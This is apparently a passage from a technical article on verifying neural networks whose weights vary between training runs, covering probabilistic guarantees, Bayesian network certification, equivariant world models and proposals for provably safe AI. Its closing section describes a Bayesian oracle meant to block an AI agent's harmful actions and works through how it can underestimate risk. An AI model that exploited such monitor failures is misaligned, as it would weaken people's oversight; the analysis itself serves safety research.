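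Another fault depended on the seed. During validation, the researchers examined how variation in the 2022 forecasts was split between large and small spatial scales, and noticed that one of the networks had produced several unstable forecasts. They discarded that network, trained a replacement from a different seed, and checked that it behaved normally. The ensemble therefore represents the networks that pass this check, and anyone who retrains FGN without the check would be sampling from a different pipeline.

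## What can be verified when the network is not fixed

FGN's developers could examine each trained network and replace any that produced unstable forecasts. A regulator who approves a training pipeline, however, has to make claims about networks that nobody has trained yet. These claims can take several forms, and a pipeline can satisfy one but not another.

### Four guarantees

Let T be a set of inputs, such as images of blocked roads, and let S be the set of acceptable outputs. For networks with deterministic outputs, there are four main guarantees:

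| Guarantee | Exact statement |
|---|---|
| Frozen | f(x; w₀) is in S for every x in T |
| Set | f(x; w) is in S for every x in T and every w in a set W |
| Fraction | P_w[f(x; w) is in S for every x in T] ≥ 1 − d |
| Averaged | P_w[f(x; w) is in S] ≥ 1 − d for each x in T separately |

The frozen guarantee applies to one weight file, w₀. The fraction guarantee allows a share d of the weight distribution to fail, but the remaining networks must handle every input. The averaged guarantee applies to the averaged map, and it allows different networks to fail on different inputs.

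Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that the probability in the fraction guarantee is at most the lowest probability in the averaged guarantee. A network that handles every input in T also handles any particular one. The fraction guarantee therefore implies the averaged guarantee with the same d, but the converse is false.

They can disagree, as an example with nine foggy scenes and two pipelines shows. Each pipeline returns one of ten networks with equal probability. In pipeline 1, one network detects the obstacle in all nine scenes, and each of the other nine misses it in one scene, a different scene for each network. In pipeline 2, nine networks detect the obstacle in all nine scenes, and the tenth detects it in none.

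| Guarantee, with d = 0.2 | Pipeline 1 | Pipeline 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, for a file that holds a perfect network | True | True |
| Set, for all ten networks | False | False |
| Fraction | False (10% of networks pass) | True (90% pass) |
| Averaged | True (90% in each scene) | True (90% in each scene) |

The two pipelines have the same averaged map, so no proof that uses only that map can distinguish them. A vehicle that encounters all nine scenes has a 10 percent chance of detecting every obstacle with a network from pipeline 1 and a 90 percent chance with one from pipeline 2. Calculating as if the weights were redrawn for each scene gives 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent, which is wrong for both pipelines.

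### What a few trained networks can show

An engineer can test the fraction guarantee by training n networks from fresh seeds and checking each one. If a fraction p of all runs fail the check, all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit on p at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Networks trained, all passing | Upper limit on the failing fraction |
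|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If n networks all pass, and n is more than about 20, the upper limit on the failure rate is close to 3/n. If only five networks are tested, the usual size of a deep ensemble, almost half of future runs could fail even though all five passed. Developers who can train only one network learn almost nothing about the pipeline when that network passes.

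The 95 percent describes the method, which will wrongly approve a pipeline at most one time in 20 if the pipeline's failing fraction is above the limit. The probability that a given pipeline is good can differ from 95 percent, because it also depends on how common bad pipelines are.

The calculation needs several assumptions:

- The seeds are independent, and the engineer counts every run. Someone who trains 80 networks and reports the 59 that passed has shown nothing of the kind.
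- Future runs use the same pipeline, including the same data. A company that adds new data every month has a new pipeline every month.
- The engineer chose the property and the number of runs before seeing the results.
- The check gives the right answer for each network.

The last assumption often fails, because a test on sample images can miss a fault. If the check overlooks a faulty network with probability m, only p(1 − m) of all runs are both faulty and caught, so the limit becomes

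p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n))/(1 − m)

With 59 passing networks and a check that misses half of all faulty ones, the limit is therefore 10 percent instead of 5.

Checking several properties also takes more runs. Suppose an engineer wants 95 percent confidence that, for every one of 20 properties, at most 5 percent of networks fail. The engineer can allow each property a 0.25 percent chance of error, which requires testing 117 networks with no failures. For a single property, with the same 5 percent limit and 95 percent confidence, an engineer who planned in advance to tolerate one failure needs 93 networks.

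A failing fraction of 5 percent may still be too high for a pipeline that runs often. A company that retrains every month would have a 46 percent chance of producing at least one failing network in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). If checking a file takes much less computation than training it, the regulator can require a new check of each file before release. The company can then use the zero-failure limit to estimate how many files it will have to discard, while safety depends on the frozen guarantee for each file it ships. The old file's certificates cannot replace that check, because the number of certified images varied greatly between seeds in Le and Cao's results.

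### Adding up the probability of safe weights

With a Bayesian neural network, the weight distribution is available as a formula or as a set of samples. A program can therefore calculate a limit on the fraction of failing networks without training any more of them. Wicker and colleagues' method has five steps:

1. Draw one set of weights from the posterior.
2. Widen each weight into an interval, which turns the single point into a box of weights.
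3. Calculate bounds on the outputs that any network in the box could give for any input in T.
4. Keep the box if all those outputs are acceptable, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat, merge the boxes that overlap, and add up the posterior probability of the safe ones.

The total is a lower bound on the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe on every input in T, because the search may miss some safe weights.

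A network that computes a · max(0, bx) has only two weights, so it can be checked by hand. Suppose a and b have independent normal distributions with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and any output from 0.5 to 1.6 is acceptable. If a and b both lie between 0.8 and 1.2, the smallest possible output is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.576 and the largest is 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.584. Every pair of weights in this box is therefore safe. The box extends two standard deviations on each side of both means, so the weights fall inside it with probability 0.9545² = 0.911.

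A second box, with a from 1.2 to 1.3 and b from 0.8 to 1.1, gives outputs between 0.864 and 1.573. It adds a probability of 0.018 and raises the lower bound to 0.929. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) also looks for boxes of unsafe weights, which give an upper bound. If a and b are both above 1.21, an input of 1.1 gives an output above 1.6. Such weights have probability 0.0003, so the true probability lies between 0.929 and 0.9997.

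For larger networks, Wicker and colleagues calculate the output bounds layer by layer. The simpler version passes intervals through the network without tracking how quantities depend on one another. For example, if a hidden value h lies between 1 and 2, interval arithmetic puts h − h between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. The other version bounds each layer with straight lines, which preserves some of these dependencies but takes about five times as long.

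Wicker and colleagues tested a network that advises pilots on avoiding a collision, with one layer of 512 hidden units. They asked for the probability that a sampled network prefers the advice to descend throughout a certain region of encounters. The interval version took 136 seconds to prove that this probability is at least 0.974, and the version with lines took 723 seconds to prove that it is at least 0.980. They also tested digit classifiers with up to about a million parameters. For one with two hidden layers of 512 units, the average lower bound was within 5 percent of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. However, these tests allowed only very small changes to each pixel, up to 0.001 for the two-layer networks.

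This approach is difficult for large networks because the probability of a box is a product over all the weights. If the weights are independent and normally distributed, a box that extends three standard deviations each way holds 99.7 percent of the probability for one weight. It holds 87 percent for 50 weights together, 7 percent for 1,000 and practically nothing for a million. In a network with 670,000 weights, roughly the number in the two-layer digit classifier, a single box would need to extend about 5.2 standard deviations each way to hold 90 percent. Every network in that box must be safe, so the method works best when the standard deviations are small and the sampled networks behave much alike. Networks from separate training runs lie far apart, so a box around one will not contain the others.

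*Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) improves the search by expanding each box in stages and using the network's gradient to decide which weights to widen. It reports bounds up to 40 percent tighter on standard image benchmarks, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both methods describe a single draw of the weights, which is kept and has to handle every input in T.

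Sampling is a simpler alternative when a verifier can handle individual networks. If 2,995 networks drawn independently from the posterior all have a frozen guarantee for T, the zero-failure limit puts the failing fraction below 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence. Wicker and colleagues object that this result could be wrong by chance, whereas their bound is certain. But both results depend on the posterior, and if it is a poor approximation or its prior is arbitrary, the resulting error may be much larger than the 5 percent chance of error that sampling adds.

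### Networks that act repeatedly

A controller uses its network many times, so a proof about it must state whether the weights change between steps. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) studies a Bayesian network that predicts how a system moves. It calculates a lower bound on the probability that the system reaches a goal within N steps without entering an unsafe region. The paper states that its model redraws the weights at every step, so the guarantee is for the map averaged over the weights.

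The calculation runs backwards from the end. Let V_k(x) be the probability of success from state x with N − k steps left. At the last step, V_N is 1 inside the goal and 0 elsewhere. For an earlier step and a safe state outside the goal,

V_k(x) = ∫ V_{k+1}(x′) · p(x′ | x) dx′

where p(x′ | x) is the averaged map under the chosen controller. Nobody can solve this exactly for a neural network, so the program divides the state space into cells. For each cell, it finds boxes of weights that lead from every point in the cell to cells with a good chance of success, and adds up their probability as before.

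Redrawing the weights makes the calculation manageable but can overstate safety. Suppose the system must cross ten cells in a row, and in each cell 1 percent of networks make a wrong move. If the weights are redrawn, the system succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904. If the weights are kept and the faulty networks are different in every cell, 10 percent of networks fail somewhere, so the probability of success is only 0.90. The difference is negligible here, but large in the earlier example where half the networks fail at step 1 and the other half at step 2. For a fixed chain of cells, an engineer can avoid this error by adding up the failure probabilities instead of multiplying the success probabilities:

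P(success with weights kept) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N)

Here d_k is the fraction of networks that may fail in cell k. The result is useful only if the sum is well below 1.

Wicker and colleagues' main experiments used a network with one hidden layer of 50 units and an agent with two position and two velocity coordinates. They also searched for controllers that maximise the proved probability, which more than tripled its average on their most challenging task compared with controllers learned purely from data. Higher dimensions are much harder, because dividing each of n dimensions into m parts gives mⁿ cells. With 50 parts per dimension, four dimensions need about 6 million cells and ten need about 10¹⁷. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by the same group (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021), reports results for more than ten dimensions,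 which such a fine grid could not cover. In the 2023 paper, Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not yet scale to leading reinforcement learning tasks.

A bound on success within N steps also doesn't cover what happens afterwards. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) prove safety for unlimited time when a Bayesian network controls a system, assuming exact equations for that system. They also object to purely probabilistic guarantees, since 99.9 percent safety is not enough for millions of vehicles.

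Most Bayesian networks cannot be perfectly safe, because normally distributed weights occasionally take extreme values. Lechner and colleagues therefore prove safety only for weights in a box W around the means. They look for a set of states, called an invariant, with three properties:

- It contains every possible starting state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- From any state in it, every network in W leads to another state in it.

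A system that starts in the invariant can then never leave it. To find an invariant, the researchers train a second network to mark the states that belong to it. A verifier looks for states that break one of the three rules, and these counterexamples become training data for the next attempt.

Their controller redraws its weights at every step, but the third property holds for every network in W, so the proof also covers a controller that draws its weights once and keeps them. It even covers the case where an opponent picks the worst weights in W at each step. The set guarantee has this advantage over the averaged guarantee, which may fail when the weights are kept.

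Lechner and colleagues tested the method on an unstable linear system, a pendulum and a collision-avoidance task, each with a state described by two or three numbers. When only the later layers had random weights, they verified boxes extending two standard deviations each way on all three tasks. When every layer had random weights, the verified boxes extended only 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations.

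To make the controller safe, they reject any draw outside W, which changes the controller being verified. With 100 independent normal weights, a box extending two standard deviations either side of each mean contains only about 1 percent of the original distribution's probability. The proof holds without exception for the restricted controller, but it establishes almost nothing about a network drawn from the original posterior or one that another training run would return.

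### Sets of maps without probabilities

The set guarantee suggests that an engineer can treat a learned component as a set of possible maps, without saying how probable each one is. This is a third option alongside treating it as a single stochastic map or as a distribution over maps. It avoids relying on a posterior with an arbitrary prior, or on an ensemble whose members may share an error.

A common way to specify such a set is a contract, which states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it must then guarantee about its outputs. For the camera network in the braking example, a contract could require a report of "blocked" with probability at least 0.90 on a blocked road and at most 0.20 on a clear one. With the same controller as before, a network that reports "blocked" with probability q makes the vehicle brake with probability

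0.10 · (1 − q) + 0.95 · q = 0.10 + 0.85q

On a blocked road, q is between 0.90 and 1, so the vehicle brakes with probability between 0.865 and 0.95. On a clear road, it brakes with probability between 0.10 and 0.27. The engineer can calculate these bounds once, and they apply to every future network that satisfies the contract.

A contract also combines well with the zero-failure limit. If 59 networks from the pipeline all satisfy it, then at 95 percent confidence at least 95 percent of future networks will too. Nothing is known about the rest, so the engineer must allow for networks that never report "blocked". For a network drawn at random, the probability of braking at one blocked road is then at least

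0.95 × 0.865 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.827

This interval assumes nothing about the weight distribution beyond what the 59 runs showed. For a whole fleet, the engineer must still use the separate figures, because there is a probability of at least 0.95 that every vehicle meets the 0.865 standard, but if they don't all meet it, perhaps none of them does.

Imprecise probability is the general theory of such calculations. It represents uncertainty about which probabilities are correct with a set of distributions, and gives the lowest and highest probability of an event across the set. Combining components is difficult because the answer depends on who makes each choice and when. Suppose a person chooses 0 or 1 and a fair coin also gives 0 or 1. If the person chooses before the coin is flipped, the two numbers match with probability exactly ½. If the person sees the coin before choosing, the probability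 can be anything from 0 to 1. A theory that allows every unknown choice to depend on whatever came before it will therefore give different answers when an engineer reorders two independent steps.

Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional Imprecise Probability*, solve this by giving each unknown choice a name. Parts of a system share a choice if they refer to the same name; otherwise their choices are separate. Components can then be joined in sequence or side by side, as a Markov category requires, and the resulting bounds are tighter than those from the usual approach, which uses sets of distributions.

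For a trained network, the name plays the same role as the weight wire. In pipeline 1, each network misses at most one of the nine foggy scenes. The worst case is therefore one missed obstacle if the analysis uses the same named network for all nine scenes, but nine if it picks the worst network separately for each scene. An engineer who forgets that the network stays the same would reject a system that can tolerate one missed obstacle.

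Even with named choices, the set treatment can be too cautious to use. A network that training returns for one seed in a billion counts as much as one that it returns for half of all seeds. Uncertainty also accumulates. If each of ten independent parts works with a probability between 0.9 and 1, the probability that they all work could be anywhere from 0.35 to 1. And if the set leaves out networks that the pipeline can return, the conclusion is no longer cautious. The treatment is most useful when there is a reason to believe that the set is small, beyond being unable to think of other networks that belong in it.

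### Making the set smaller

An added constraint can determine a model's answers where the training data do not. Suppose a model must answer yes or no about a scene in four orientations, but the training data show only one. There are eight possible combinations of answers for the other three, and held-out data from the first orientation cannot distinguish them. If the architecture forces the answer to stay the same when the scene rotates, only one combination remains.

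Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, applies this idea to networks that predict motion. These networks are equivariant, which means that rotating the scene and the action rotates the prediction in the same way. Write s for the state, a for the action, s′ for the true next state and g for a rotation. If both the network and the real motion have this symmetry, the prediction error after rotating everything is

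‖f(gs, ga) − gs′‖ = ‖g · (f(s, a) − s′)‖ = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖

The first step uses the network's symmetry, and the second uses the fact that rotation preserves length. Neither depends on the weights, so the result is a set guarantee in which W contains every weight setting the architecture allows. It therefore holds for any seed and optimiser.

To test whether this helps with planning, Wang used PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block. The networks learned from scenes in one quarter of the possible orientations. A planner then used their predictions to turn the block to a target angle, both in familiar orientations and in the other three quarters. Wang trained five networks of each kind, each with new data and a new optimisation seed, and measured how much the final angular error rose in the unseen orientations.

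| Seed | Ordinary network | Symmetry-respecting network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10.3° | −0.3° |
| 2 | +10.7° | +0.3° |
| 3 | +7.1° | −0.1° |
| 4 | +4.5° | −3.8° |
| 5 | +15.2° | −1.0° |
| Mean | +9.6° | −1.0° |

Wang gives 95 percent intervals of 6.1° to 13.1° for the ordinary networks and −2.4° to 0.5° for the others. These use a normal approximation, which makes the intervals too narrow for five runs. Student's t distribution gives about 4.6° to 14.6° and −3.0° to 1.1°, which still do not overlap. Five successes alone are consistent with as many as 45 percent of future seeds behaving worse. The theorem rules this out for predictions, but the whole control loop is guaranteed only if the planner also respects the symmetry.

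The planner in the five-seed study did not respect the symmetry. A separate test used the same planner with one symmetry-respecting network and one ordinary network. Rotating the scene changed the symmetry-respecting network's error by up to 34° on individual tasks, although the average change was close to zero. With a planner that respected the symmetry, that network's error changed by at most 0.00005° across 48 tasks, while the ordinary network's error rose by 3.7° on average.

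The comparison also favours the constrained networks because the ordinary networks, despite having more than five times as many weights, never trained on rotated copies of the data. When Wang added rotated copies covering the whole circle, the ordinary networks' error was only about 7 percent higher in unseen orientations than in familiar ones, averaged over three seeds. Engineers who know the symmetry can therefore get most of the practical benefit from data alone, but they can't get a proof that covers every seed this way.

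The guarantee also covers only how the error varies, not how large it is. A network that always predicts no movement satisfies the symmetry exactly but is useless. In Wang's three-dimensional experiments, the constrained network's error was 0.43 on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. The real motion must also have the symmetry. When Wang added a gravity-like force in a fixed direction, the constrained network's error in new orientations roughly tripled as the force grew. It stayed below the ordinary network's error at all 12 strengths tested, although this experiment used only one seed.

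These experiments are all small and by one author, but they show the two things that make a constraint useful. The constraint removed functions that the training data allowed, and an engineer could state the assumption behind it and check whether it was true of the system.

### Proposals for provable safety

Some researchers want to prove safety properties of much more capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that share three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

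This moves part of the problem from the AI system to the world model. If the world model is itself a trained network, a proof about one frozen copy holds for that copy's predictions, and training with another seed might have produced a model that predicts something else for the same plan. The three treatments of a learned component then apply to the world model. A proof can average over the possible models at each step, keep one model throughout each simulated future, or require the plan to be safe in every model in a set.

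*Certified World Models* (2026), a companion to Wang's study, gives a small example of a world model with its own guarantee. Its symmetry-respecting model and planner had the same angular error inside and outside the familiar orientations for all three seeds tested. An ordinary network with the same planner had an error 1.1 to 2.2 times as high outside those orientations as inside. The guarantee covers rotations of one simulated task, which is far from covering everything an AI system might affect.

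Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, combine probabilities with worst-case reasoning. They consider a program that holds many hypotheses about the world and must decide whether to block a proposed action. Let π(h) be the posterior probability of hypothesis h, and let r(h) be the probability that the action causes harm if h is true. Instead of averaging r(h), the program looks for a hypothesis that is both plausible and pessimistic, by finding the one with the largest product π(h) · r(h). Call it h̃, and let h* be the true hypothesis. By the choice of h̃,

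π(h*) · r(h*) ≤ π(h̃) · r(h̃)

and therefore

r(h*) ≤ r(h̃) · π(h̃)/π(h*)

If no hypothesis has a higher posterior probability than the true one, the fraction on the right is at most 1. The true risk is then no higher than r(h̃), so the program can safely compare r(h̃) with its limit. With enough independent observations, the true hypothesis will have the highest posterior probability, provided it has a positive prior and the observations can distinguish it from the others.

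Underspecification can break the second condition. Suppose two hypotheses fit all the data equally well and differ only in fog, and the prior gives the false one probability 0.9 and the true one 0.1. More data from clear weather will not change these probabilities. Suppose also that the action causes harm in fog with probability 0.1 under the false hypothesis and 0.8 under the true one. Multiplying each hypothesis's probability by its probability of harm gives 0.09 for the false one and 0.08 for the true one, so the program selects the false hypothesis and estimates the risk at 0.1, when it is actually 0.8.

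The inequality still holds, because 0.1 × 0.9/0.1 = 0.9, which is above 0.8. To use it, the program would need a lower limit on the probability of the true hypothesis, which it cannot get from the data. A more cautious program could ignore the posterior and block any action that is dangerous under at least one hypothesis that fits the data. It would block this action, but with a varied enough set of hypotheses it might block nearly everything. Observations in fog would resolve the conflict between the two hypotheses, as would a constraint that rules one of them out for a reason engineers can check.
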